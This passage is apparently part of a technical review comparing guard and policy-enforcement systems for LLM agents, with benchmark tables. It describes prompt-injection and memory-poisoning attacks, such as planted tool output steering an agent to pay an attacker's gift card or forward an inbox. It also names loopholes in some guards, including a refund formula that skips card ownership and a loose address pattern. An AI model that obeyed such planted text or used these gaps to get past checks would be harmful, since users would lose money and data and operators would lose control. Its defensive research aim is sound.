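| Only the notice rule | 2.0 | 0.38 | 0.62 | −0.24 |
| Only the authorisation rule | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.76 |
| Both rules | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 | −0.85 |

With the threshold ε at −0.3, ShieldAgent blocks the unauthorised deletion but allows the deletion without notice, although it has formally established that this deletion breaks a rule. At this threshold it would allow any combination of broken rules whose weights add up to less than about 0.62. With ε at 0, it would block both deletions. A threshold above 0 would block even a fully compliant deletion in this example, because that scores exactly 0.

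A threshold of 0 does not make every rule binding, though, because some rules require an action. For example, a third rule with weight 1.0 might require deleting the data if the owner asks for erasure. Once the owner has asked, doing nothing breaks this rule. For a deletion without notice, A is now 3.0 and B is still 2.5, so the difference is +0.24 and the deletion passes. The duty to erase has outweighed the duty to notify. The organisation might want that result, but it depends on the weights, which are not in the policy document.

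Physical rules do not affect this calculation. The guard has already fixed the state predicates, so a rule about private data belonging to the "red" class has the same value whether or not the agent deletes anything, and it cancels out. Chen and colleagues include physical rules partly to compensate for predicates that a model has judged wrongly, but the rules cannot do that with the current formula.

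The weights come from labelled trajectories. If an action labelled safe breaks a rule and gets a negative score, training lowers that rule's weight. But training stops as soon as the score has the right sign. An unsafe action that scores −0.01 counts as correctly handled, and an operator who later sets ε to −0.3 would let it through. A tolerant threshold therefore needs its own test on labelled cases.

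Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) object to deciding by probability and use explicit rules in *QuadSentinel*. In their example, an agent tries to publish an access key. One model marks the predicates "sensitive information" and "publishes content" as true, and a rule forbids the two together, so the guard can give both facts as the reason for refusing. They report that QuadSentinel performs better overall than ShieldAgent on two benchmarks. However, the guard still depends on the discretion of models, since one judges which predicates are true and another makes the final ruling, which may not be a denial if the violation is minor.

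### How ShieldAgent performed

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark from 960 instructions in six web environments, including an online shop, a forum and GitLab. For each instruction, they collected a compliant trajectory and used two attacks to produce unsafe ones. One plants malicious examples in the agent's memory, and the other alters the web page. They report 3,110 unsafe trajectories in the main text, but their appendix lists 1,555 unsafe and 1,555 safe.

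All the guards in the comparison received the same policies, and the results date from 2025, with GPT-4o as the main model.

| Guard | Accuracy, memory attack | Accuracy, web-page attack | False positives | Violated rules identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 73.3% | 75.8% | 7.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o checking every rule in turn | 82.0% | 81.6% | 16.6% | 72.0% |
| GuardAgent | 81.4% | 84.8% | 12.5% | 63.0% |
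| ShieldAgent | 90.4% | 91.7% | 4.8% | 90.1% |

The last two columns average the two attacks. ShieldAgent beat the other guards on every measure, and it needed fewer model queries than GuardAgent or the rule-by-rule check. False positives matter most for an operator with a long rulebook, because checking every rule separately gives a model many chances to raise a false alarm. The rule-by-rule check flagged about one safe trajectory in six.

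ShieldAgent's headline gain of 11.3% matches its relative improvement over checking every rule in turn, from an average of 81.8% to 91.05%, or about 9 percentage points. It led GuardAgent, the better of the earlier guards on average, by about 8 points. If safe and unsafe trajectories count equally in the accuracy figures, ShieldAgent missed about 13% of the unsafe ones.

The benchmark also cannot show whether the extraction step missed a clause. Chen and colleagues aimed their attacks at policies they had already extracted from the documents, so no attack targets a missed clause.

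ShieldAgent also led on three existing benchmarks. On ST-WebAgentBench, which tests whether web agents respect limits such as user consent, its accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 84.0% for GuardAgent. On AgentHarm, a set of malicious requests, it was 86.9% against 78.4%. In the caption to the detailed AgentHarm results, Chen and colleagues write that they shifted the numbers by 0.1 in an alternating pattern, without giving a reason. The shift is far too small to explain the lead, but it makes those results unreliable for comparing close scores.

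The least encouraging results come from the live test, in which ShieldAgent checked a web agent step by step and gave it feedback. Chen and colleagues measured how many of the successfully completed tasks also followed the policy. In GitLab, that share rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so nearly half of the completed tasks still broke a rule. The highest share was 80.5%, in the maps environment, where the agent had reached 67.9% without a guard. The measure excludes tasks the agent failed to complete, so it doesn't show whether the guard made the agent less useful.

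### Proving the checking code correct

GuardAgent writes new code for each case, so nobody can inspect the code before it runs. *VeriGuard*, by Google researchers Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), moves this work to before deployment. A model writes one checking function for a policy, and the system proves that the function meets its specification. The system then calls the function before each of the agent's actions.

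The process starts with a request such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses", together with a description of the agent. A model drafts the function and, separately, the conditions the function must satisfy. It then lists ambiguities and asks the user about them. For this request, it might ask whether a subsidiary's addresses count as company addresses. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible answers. Next, a model writes test cases and revises the function until the function passes them or the model reaches a limit on attempts.

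The final stage is a proof. Miculicich and colleagues use Nagini, a program that verifies Python code, to establish a statement of the form

{precondition} function {postcondition}

which means that whenever the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition holds at the end. In a simplified version of the email case, the precondition is that the function receives a list of addresses. The postcondition is that if the function returns "allow", every address on the list belongs to the company. Suppose the draft checks only the first address. The proof fails, because a list with an outside address in second place would get through, and the model has to correct the code. Tests might have missed this case, whereas the proof covers lists of every length.

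The proof shows only that the function matches the generated conditions. Miculicich and colleagues say that a person has to confirm that those conditions match what the user meant. The proof also doesn't cover the function's inputs, such as the list of recipients, which a language model fills in at run time by reading the agent's text.

The instructions for that step show how this can fail. They give the model a sample message addressed to one email address and to someone called Dona, whose address is not given. The sample answer lists "dona@example.com" anyway. If the agent's email program sent Dona's copy to a private account, the proven function would have approved an address that the model made up. The function would also not check any recipient that the model overlooked.

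Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents through direct and planted instructions, poisoned memory and hidden triggers. Without a guard, attacks succeeded between 50% and 64% of the time on average, depending on the agent's model. No attacks succeeded against VeriGuard or against a much simpler guard, a model asked directly whether the action complied with the policy. But agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard than with the simpler guard (63.3% versus 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 85.1% versus 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4).

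It is unclear how much of that advantage comes from verified code. When VeriGuard only blocked the offending action, task success with Gemini 2.5 Flash was 38.1%, slightly below the simple guard's. The higher figure came from a version that withheld the suspicious tool call and asked the agent to plan again.

The proof made no visible difference to security. When Miculicich and colleagues added the stages one by one, the first draft of the policy cut attack success from 53.5% to 10.0%, and the clarifying and testing stages brought it to zero before the proof began. The benchmark therefore could not measure any further improvement from the proof. Any benefit from the proof would come on rare inputs that neither the tests nor the attacks included.

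### Short rulebooks and long ones

GuardAgent, AGrail and VeriGuard have all faced the hospital questions and the web tasks, and so has GPT-4o with nothing more than a prompt.

| Guard | Hospital questions, accuracy | Web tasks, accuracy | Web tasks, violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 97.2% | 96.0% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o, one example | 92.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| GuardAgent (GPT-4) | 98.7% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
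| AGrail (GPT-4o) | 97.8% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| VeriGuard (GPT-4o) | 100% | 95.1% | 99.0% |

The prompts and base models differ, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Still, a plain prompt with one example did best on the web tasks. VeriGuard caught almost every violation there but also blocked about 9% of the permitted tasks. When a policy has only six short rules, a capable model can read and apply them all, so extra components add little.

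On ShieldAgent's benchmark, which draws on 1,080 rules, GPT-4o with the whole policy in its prompt was right about 75% of the time and identified fewer than a third of the violated rules. Retrieving only the rules for the current action and testing them one by one improved the results substantially. So the case for a guard agent is strongest when the policy is too long for a model to apply in one pass. That length depends on the model, and current models can probably handle far longer policies than GPT-4o could.

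### Rules about what the customer said

All of these guards have trouble with rules about conversation. Kang and colleagues point out that GuardAgent's toolbox has no function for reading earlier dialogue, and that Chen and colleagues did not test ShieldAgent on long conversations with a customer. Neither design has a dedicated way to confirm that a customer saw a summary and agreed to it.

PolicyGuard also turns the policy into checks, but it uses a model to apply them. Before deployment, a model converts the policy into a checklist for each tool that changes data. When the agent proposes a call to one of these tools, a second model reads the whole conversation, the policy and the checklist. It marks each requirement as met or not, then approves the call or tells the agent what is missing, such as an offer of insurance.

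On the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, PolicyGuard raised the share that an agent got right in all four attempts from 46% to 58% with GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each result is uncertain because there were so few tasks, but the three together support a real effect. With GPT 5.4, the whole gain came from tasks where the agent had to refuse an improper request. It got all 24 of those right in all four attempts, up from 18, but still only 5 of the 26 that required a change to a booking.

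For comparison, Kang and colleagues ran ToolGuard, which turns the same policy into Python code that receives only the arguments of a call. It helped GPT 5.4 slightly, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share fell from 72% to 58% because the code blocked legitimate changes. PolicyGuard also depended on the conversation. When a version without the checklist ran without access to the conversation, none of the 104 attempts at tasks requiring a change succeeded.

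Removing the policy text and keeping only the generated checklist did less damage, but the guard blocked 60% of proposed changes instead of 44% because it no longer had the policy to help it identify which checklist items didn't apply. This is evidence against fully replacing the policy with generated checks.

Mistakes in translating policy into rules help explain why designers of guard agents keep a model involved at run time. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a model that turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule blocking every tool until the user had logged in, including the two lookup tools that perform the login. A guard that can read the original sentence might notice the mistake and allow the lookups, whereas a fixed program would enforce the rule as written and no customer could log in. Yu and colleagues nevertheless prefer the fixed program, and argue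 that such defects should be found before deployment.

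## The case for reviewed rules enforced by a fixed program

A person could catch the faulty login rule in NOMOS by reading it or by trying to log in once. Supporters of fixed programs therefore want people to approve every rule before deployment and an ordinary program to decide whether each action complies. A language model may help draft the rules, but it takes no part in the decision. The program gives the same answer whenever it receives the same evidence, and planted text cannot make it grant an exception. However, people have to work out in advance what the agent will need to do.

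### Triggers, conditions and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and the response if the conditions hold. In their example, a user often sends money to his son Bob, and the agent might one day pay a different Bob. In slightly simplified form, the rule is:

- Trigger: Transfer
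- Check: NOT is_to_family_member
- Enforce: user_inspection

Before the agent transfers money, the program checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. A payment to the user's son goes through, but a payment to a new colleague waits until the user confirms it.

AgentSpec has four responses. It can stop the task, ask the user, run a predefined action such as slowing a car down, or tell the agent's model which rule it broke and have it plan again. The last response uses a model, but only after the program has found that the rule applies. An operator who wants no model involved can leave that response out.

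Wang and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that writes and runs Python, using 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. These counts fit the claim that AgentSpec catches over 90% of risky code if two categories are excluded because the agent's code in them lacked the flaw it had been told to include. Reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. A false alarm does little harm when a person can review it, but it would block harmless code if the rule's response were "stop". The rules were based on the test set's own descriptions of the risks, so the results provide little evidence of how well they handle unfamiliar risks.

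In simulated household tasks, the agent no longer completed any hazardous instructions, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which prevented 96 of the hazards, lets the agent pour a liquid only if the target is on a list of things that may get wet. The rule protects laptops without anyone having to identify them as a hazard in advance, but it also blocks pouring onto anything harmless that is missing from the list.

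Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write rules. From a vague guideline about dangerous pouring, it wrote a rule that banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant. Its traffic rules prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while the hand-written rules did so in all eight. Mistakes like these are the reason to have a person approve each rule.

### Rules about order, checked by a solver

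Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, object that AgentSpec offers no formal guarantee and cannot refer to the data behind the tools, such as which card paid for an order. Their system, Agent-C, has a language for rules about the order of tool calls. "Before" requires an earlier call, "After" requires a later one, and "Seq" requires two calls in sequence. "Forall" is for rules about every call of a kind, and "Exists" is for rules about at least one.

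One of their rules says that before the agent reads an order, it must have looked up the customer by email. The lookup must have succeeded, and the customer it found must own that order. Agent-C translates any "Before" rule into a logical formula of this shape:

∀t . (call at t is P and meets condition 1) ⇒ ∃t′ < t . (call at t′ is Q and meets condition 2)

Here P is reading the order and Q is the email lookup. The rule connects the customer to the order through its second condition, which can compare the two calls.

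Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trajectory and uses the solver Z3 to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. It has to consider continuations because a rule like "after opening a file, close it" can be satisfied by a later call. Agent-C therefore allows the agent to open the file and checks when the task ends whether the agent closed it. If the agent did not, Agent-C ends the run in an error state, but it cannot undo the earlier call. Its theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end normally.

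When a call fails the check, Agent-C steers the model towards one that complies. If the operator runs an open-weight model, Agent-C can discard the text of the rejected call, make the same choice less likely, and continue generating from that point. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again. After a set number of failures, it records an error instead of a tool call.

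Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a judge model that Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (*DynaGuard*, 2025) trained to check conversations against policies written in ordinary language. The agents ran on three Qwen3 models and did retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. The last two columns show the share of ordinary tasks that the largest model completed without breaking a rule.

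| Guard | Average conformance | Retail completions, Qwen3-32B | Airline completions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.79% | 25.5% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 82.27% | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 35.8% |

A guard that releases only the calls its formulas accept will score 100% whenever the scoring uses the same rules, so task completion is a better measure of its value. On that measure, Agent-C clearly leads in retail and trails AgentSpec slightly in airline. DynaGuard's poor results are weak evidence against trained judges in general, because Hoover and colleagues trained it on chatbot conversations, typically with policies of three or four rules, and here it had to apply a company's whole policy document to tool calls.

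Stronger models also broke rules on adversarial tasks. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules on 93% of ordinary retail tasks but on only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones. It carried out the harmful goal in 5 of those 17 tasks, compared with none when it ran with Agent-C.

The rules can still be wrong. The retail policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Agent-C's formula accepts a payment method if it matches the original or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". It does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless another check covers this, Agent-C would allow a refund to a stranger's gift card and count it as compliant.

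### How LeanGuard decides

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tie each decision more closely to company records and prove that the deciding program follows its rules. They write policies in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the same definitions can run as code and appear in proofs.

When the agent proposes a call, an adapter built for the company's systems takes a snapshot of the backend, the database that holds the real orders and accounts. The adapter validates the call's arguments and extracts the facts needed to apply the policy. Each snapshot includes a fingerprint of the records the decision depends on, so LeanGuard can detect whether they have changed since. LeanGuard also keeps a journal of earlier events. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a planted note saying that the customer has approved a payment does not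 affect the decision.

Three operators let a rule refer to the journal:

| Operator | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PREVIOUS | The condition held at the preceding relevant event | The last event on this order was a read |
| ONCE | A matching event happened earlier | The agent has identified the customer |
| SINCE | A condition has held continuously since an earlier event | Access has stayed active since the user granted it |

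A rule can limit an operator to a time window or to events that share a customer, conversation or resource. If it limits ONCE to events for one order, a check on another customer's order cannot satisfy the condition.

Policies contain three kinds of rules. A permit places an action in an authorised class, and LeanGuard denies any action that no permit covers. A requirement adds a condition that must also hold, such as the customer's confirmation. A forbid blocks an action whatever the permits allow. Let p, r and f stand for the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to a call. The admission rule is then:

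allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₖ) ∧ (r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₘ) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬fₙ) ∧ ErrorFree

LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and every relevant part evaluates without an error. The last condition, called ErrorFree, makes the check fail closed. Suppose a forbid blocks payments from frozen accounts, and the account's status is missing from the database. A program without this condition might treat "the account is frozen" as false, skip the forbid, and let the payment through. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and denies the call.

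The soundness theorem states that whenever LeanGuard returns "allow", the call satisfies the admission rule, as defined separately in temporal logic. Lean checked that the running program agrees with this definition for every possible history. The proof would fail if, for example, the program looked for a confirmation in the wrong conversation. Lean does this check once, when the policy is built, so individual calls need no new proof.

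The guarantee depends on the adapter reporting the backend faithfully, every consequential call passing through LeanGuard, and the reviewed rules matching what the company meant. The theorem does not establish that last condition, since it would also hold for a policy that contained Agent-C's gift-card formula.

### One payment, before and after confirmation

Sankar and colleagues illustrate this with a retail exchange that involves a price difference. Planted text in a tool's output tells the agent to settle the difference with a gift card that belongs to the attacker. Without a guard, the agent does so and never asks the customer. With LeanGuard, the first call fails two requirements:

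| Check | First call | Call after confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| A permit covers the exchange tool | Holds | Holds |
| The order belongs to the customer | Holds | Holds |
| The payment method is on the account | Fails | Holds |
| The customer confirmed this exact exchange | Fails | Holds |
| The evidence is complete | Holds | Holds |
| Decision | Deny | Allow |

After the denial, the agent asks the customer to confirm, and a trusted screen outside the conversation shows the details of the exchange. The customer confirms an exchange that uses a payment method on the account. LeanGuard ties the confirmation to that action, its arguments, the order, and the state of the records at the time. If the agent then changed the payment method, the confirmation would no longer match.

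LeanGuard records the admitted call in its journal before the tool runs. If the payment service times out, nobody knows whether the money moved, and an agent that retried might charge the customer twice. The record prevents an automatic retry, and the customer's confirmation works only once.

Recording consent is the weak point, because the theorem covers whether an unused confirmation exists but not whether the customer agreed. The experiments used a separate model in place of the trusted screen to read the conversation. An audit found that it sometimes produced wrong confirmations, including one that omitted a limit the customer had set on the payment. Having the customer press a button would avoid this, but an agent that takes consent over a phone call would still need something to interpret speech.

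### Company rules and five Qwen models

A model drafted the rules for τ²-bench and people corrected them, producing 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. Sankar and colleagues ran 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

Replaying the unguarded runs showed that the agents had executed at least 33 calls that changed records and broke the Lean policy, in 28 of 1,390 runs (2%). The true number may be higher because a replay cannot show whether the customer had consented. The count also excludes calls that only read data, so it would miss an agent that disclosed an order to the wrong person.

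With LeanGuard, the agents executed no call that the policy forbids, as the design ensures. With TS-Guard, the trained judge from *ToolSafe*, they executed such calls in 1.6% of runs, and the difference from running with no guard could be due to chance.

Task success fell from 72.7% without a guard to 68.9% when LeanGuard denied actions without explanation, a statistically significant drop. When LeanGuard named the failed rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, and the drop was not significant. Nearly all of the loss came from retail tasks, where success fell by about eight points with or without the hint. Overly strict rules may explain part of the loss. One rule, which lets an agent modify each order only once, was involved in 158 denials, and Sankar and colleagues describe it as stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

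LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across both guarded versions. Sankar and colleagues sort the violations into five categories, and a call can fall into more than one. Another 72 stops came from faults in the adapter.

| Category | Calls | What usually went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation failure | 572 | The customer had not confirmed a change, or did not own the record |
| Invalid invocation | 551 | The agent tried to use tools on the customer's own phone |
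| Temporal incompatibility | 411 | The agent acted before identifying the customer or reading the record |
| Policy prohibition | 313 | The policy ruled the action out, often an airline cancellation or a retail return |
| State incompatibility | 157 | The record was in the wrong state, such as an order not yet delivered |

A list of allowed tools alone would stop most of the invalid invocations, but catching authorisation and temporal failures requires LeanGuard's backend snapshot and journal.

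Sankar and colleagues also had the largest Qwen model judge whether each run followed the original policy, including the parts not translated into Lean. It flagged 9.7% of runs without a guard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and hints. Some of the remaining flags were errors the judge made because it could not see the records. Others reflected real gaps in the Lean rules, which did not cover, for example, agents transferring customers to a human too early.

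### LeanGuard under attack

Since τ²-bench has no attackers, Sankar and colleagues also used the attack suite from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). DTap has more than 50 simulated environments in 14 domains, with working imitations of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Of its 6,682 tasks, 3,876 are attacks. In a direct attack, the user asks for something harmful. In an indirect attack, the user's request is legitimate, but a third party plants instructions in the material, tools or skills that the agent uses. An automated attacker tuned the attacks against a stand-in agent. Code inspects the environment afterwards to see, for example, whether an unauthorised payment went through.

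DTap's results also support checking calls before they run. Some of the agents tested on it often carried out a harmful action and only then refused the request. A filter on the agent's final answer would check the refusal only after the harm had occurred.

LeanGuard's tests covered seven domains. Across these domains, people had to review 199 contracts, one per tool, each stating what arguments the tool takes and what it changes. The session had permission to read the customer's records and public data, but not to write anything.

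| Setting | Benign tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven domains, no guard | 53.1% | 57.9% | 22.3% |
| Seven domains, LeanGuard | 12.5% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Telecom, no guard | 75.1% | 55.1% | 13.0% |
| Telecom, LeanGuard | 75.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Travel, no guard | 66.6% | 64.3% | 19.8% |
| Travel, LeanGuard | 0% | 0% | 9.7% |

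Most of the protection and most of the damage to benign tasks came from the missing write permissions. A travel agent that cannot book anything can make neither fraudulent nor legitimate bookings. About half of the benign tasks lost under LeanGuard were medical cases in which it refused to register the patient. The rates exclude runs that the benchmark could not score, which were about 10% of runs without a guard and 14% with one.

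Sankar and colleagues cite the telecom result as evidence that protection need not reduce usefulness. But benign telecom tasks rarely require writing, so the result does not show that LeanGuard can tell a good write from a bad one. The τ²-bench tasks do require legitimate writes but include no attackers. Neither test combined attackers with an agent that had permission to make changes, which is the situation most companies would face.

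LeanGuard allowed no state-changing calls in the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm came from what the agent told people, such as a false statement of company policy or a manipulated diagnosis, and a guard on tool calls cannot prevent that.

### Rules about what influenced an action

LeanGuard's operators treat the past as a sequence. This fits poorly when several agents work at once, because an earlier event may not have influenced the action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that instead records which events may have influenced which. It stores messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph and links each event to the later ones that may depend on it.

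They write policies in Datalog, a database language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. This policy blocks an email or other external message if untrusted material influenced it and it may carry secrets:

Deny(a) ← ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

Tainted(e) ← UntrustedInput(e)

Tainted(e) ← DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d)

The arrow means "if", and the commas mean "and". Under the last line, event e is tainted if it depends on a tainted event d. Two similar rules define HasSecret.

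Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document that contains planted instructions, opens a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. The email depends on both files, so FORGE derives that it is tainted and may carry a secret, and blocks it. If a policy derives both "allow" and "deny" for the same action, FORGE denies it. Like LeanGuard's theorem, FORGE's guarantee assumes that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. A missing link in the graph could hide an influence, and an unnecessary link could block a harmless action.

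FORGE cannot detect which parts of its input a model used, so it links each output to every message in the model's history, including any that did not affect the output. The rule would therefore block the email in the example even if the email contained only a harmless summary of the vendor's document.

The graph is most useful for approvals across several agents. In one test, five agents searched drug records under a rule that let an agent query a US Food and Drug Administration database only if an approval was linked to its own session, so one agent could not rely on another's approval. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE. With it, they made none and still answered every question correctly.

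On τ²-bench, Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and retail policies into Datalog and tested three frontier models. Average task success rose by 6.8 percentage points in airline, to 81.5%, and by 1.1 points in retail, to 87.4%. LeanGuard lowered retail success with the Qwen models, so the effect of enforcement by a fixed program on task success varies. The tests used different models and different rules, so it is impossible to say which difference mattered more.

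A test on AgentDojo isolates the effect of the rules better because it used the same agent and enforcement program with two policies. The agent ran on GPT-4o, with the user's request repeated after each batch of tool results as an extra defence. One policy, an information-flow policy from the earlier system FIDES, blocked consequential calls whenever the agent had untrusted material in its context. The other, from Palumbo and colleagues, checked whether the user had requested the action and where its target came from.

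| Policy enforced by FORGE | Benign tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FIDES information-flow policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Palumbo and colleagues' policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The two policies gave nearly the same protection, but the agent completed almost twice as many benign tasks under the second one. Careful rule-writing can therefore recover much of the usefulness lost under a blunt policy.

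### Single-purpose and general agents

Fixed rules fit an airline's booking agent well, because the airline already has a rulebook and the agent has only a few tools. Rules for a general assistant are harder to write. A rule that limits email to approved contacts would block a message the user wants to send to a new landlord. It would also be too loose when the user only wants a summary of the day's meetings, because a planted instruction could still make the assistant send a private file to any approved contact.

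The results with general tools support this objection. LeanGuard stopped 2,728 general shell commands on DTap because no contract could specify in advance what an arbitrary command would do. Loosening the rule to allow them would give up the guarantee, but blocking them all takes away a tool that a coding agent needs constantly. Wang and colleagues, who favour rules, concede that existing rule-based safeguards are often too rigid. Palumbo and colleagues say that FORGE gives up automatic adaptation to unseen tasks so that policy writing stays outside the part of the system that has to be trusted.

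In return, an operator can audit the rules. A reviewer can read 583 lines of Lean before deployment, but cannot do the same with a guard model's weights or a policy that a generator writes seconds before use. Software can also check Datalog rules for contradictions and redundancy, and work out when the rules would allow a sensitive action, although these checks may be incomplete for recursive rules. If a rule is wrong, someone can correct it once, and the correction will apply to every later task.

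Review has not kept mistakes out of these systems. Agent-C's refund formula ignores who owns the gift card, and LeanGuard's read-only setup turned patients away. But anyone who compares the refund formula with the policy can find the mistake in a single line, while finding an equivalent flaw in a trained judge would take many tests. This is a good reason to use fixed rules for payments, refunds and access to records, where a company can say in advance what it allows. The case is weaker for a general assistant, because an audit can show that a rule is too strict without showing how to loosen it safely. Palumbo and colleagues' AgentDojo policy can be inspected, but it still reduced the number of completed benign tasks by about a quarter.

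## The case for writing a new policy for each task

A user might ask an assistant to "refund the person who sent me money last week" or to summarise an inbox. Transferring money is right for the first request and theft for the second, even if the recipient and amount are the same. A rule written before deployment must either allow both transfers or block both. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a general assistant needs constraints that come from the request itself.

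A person is unlikely to review a policy written for a single task before it takes effect. Supporters of this approach therefore limit what the policy-writing model can read and use a fixed program to enforce the policy.

### Writing the policy from trusted context

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, introduced the approach with a system called Conseca. A language model receives each request, along with the tool documentation and some "trusted context", meaning information the developer believes an attacker cannot alter. In the prototype, this included usernames, email addresses, folder and file names, and the date. The model never receives the contents of emails or files. For each command, the model writes whether the agent may use it, what patterns the arguments must match, and a short, human-readable reason.

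In their example, Alice asks the agent to read her unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The policy forbids deleting email. It allows sending only if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work.com address and the subject contains "urgent". But as printed, the recipient pattern only requires "@work.com" to appear somewhere in the address, so it would also accept a longer address at another domain. The pattern is therefore looser than the reason written beside it, and a program that enforces it exactly would still allow those addresses.

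Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 file and email tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent's model. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and zero with one that forbade every change. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking for all messages about security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca blocked forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails". One planted email is weak evidence, but Google Cloud now uses the design in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

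Conseca has two limitations that later systems try to address. It checks each command separately, so it cannot distinguish a single email from a flood of them. The policy writer also cannot predict actions that depend on unread content, as in "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email".

### Rewriting the policy during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) lets the model revise the policy as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email.

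1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model adds permission to read email, look up the account and post to Slack.
3. The agent finds the account name, and the model narrows posting to that account.
4. One of the recent emails contains planted text asking the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the text misleads the model, it adds permission to send email.

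Progent uses the solver Z3 to compare each new policy with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that P′ allows nothing that P did not. The change in step 3 passes this test. The changes in steps 2 and 4 both add permissions, so both need approval. This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, but the solver cannot tell an addition the task needs from one an attacker wants. An approver has to decide that. The approver can be a person, a rule for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or rejects every addition.

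On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues had set the approver to accept every added permission, which they call the worst case. The solver's test blocks nothing under that setting, so the 1.0% depends on the model rarely adding a harmful permission. Attack success was 2.5% when Progent kept the first policy for the whole task, and zero when a person reviewed every addition. Only 6% of updates added permissions, so a reviewer would have few to check.

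### A policy for the whole sequence of calls

Sapien, which Google researchers published in October 2026, avoids most rewriting of policies by referring to results that the agent has not yet seen. For the refund, the policy writer doesn't need to know the recipient. The policy can require the agent to list the user's transactions first, then send money only to someone who paid the user last week, and only the amount that person sent.

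The policy language extends regular expressions, a notation normally used for patterns in text. Here the patterns describe sequences of tool calls.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `a . b` | Call a, then b |
| `a + b` | Call a or b |
| `a*` | Call a any number of times |
| `a ∥ b` | Complete both parts, with their steps in any mixture |
| `a@x` | Save the arguments and result of call a as variable x |
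| `a(k=PREDICATE(p))` | Allow call a only if the function p accepts its argument k |
| `defer(g)` | Leave this part of the policy open, and fill it in when the function g can describe it |

The functions are ordinary Python and can read the saved variables. The policy writer produces them along with the pattern, then checks its draft against a list of common mistakes.

The policy writer cannot produce a full policy for some requests at the start. If a user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", the first policy allows the agent to fetch that page and leaves the rest unspecified. Once the page loads, the function g turns its text into an instruction, and the policy writer produces the missing part. If the page asks the agent to forward an invoice to accounting and to email Alice a summary of a file, the new part allows one forwarded message and one email, each to a fixed recipient.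 Without this step, the policy would have to allow any tool after the page loads. The drawback is that the policy writer now works from text on a web page.

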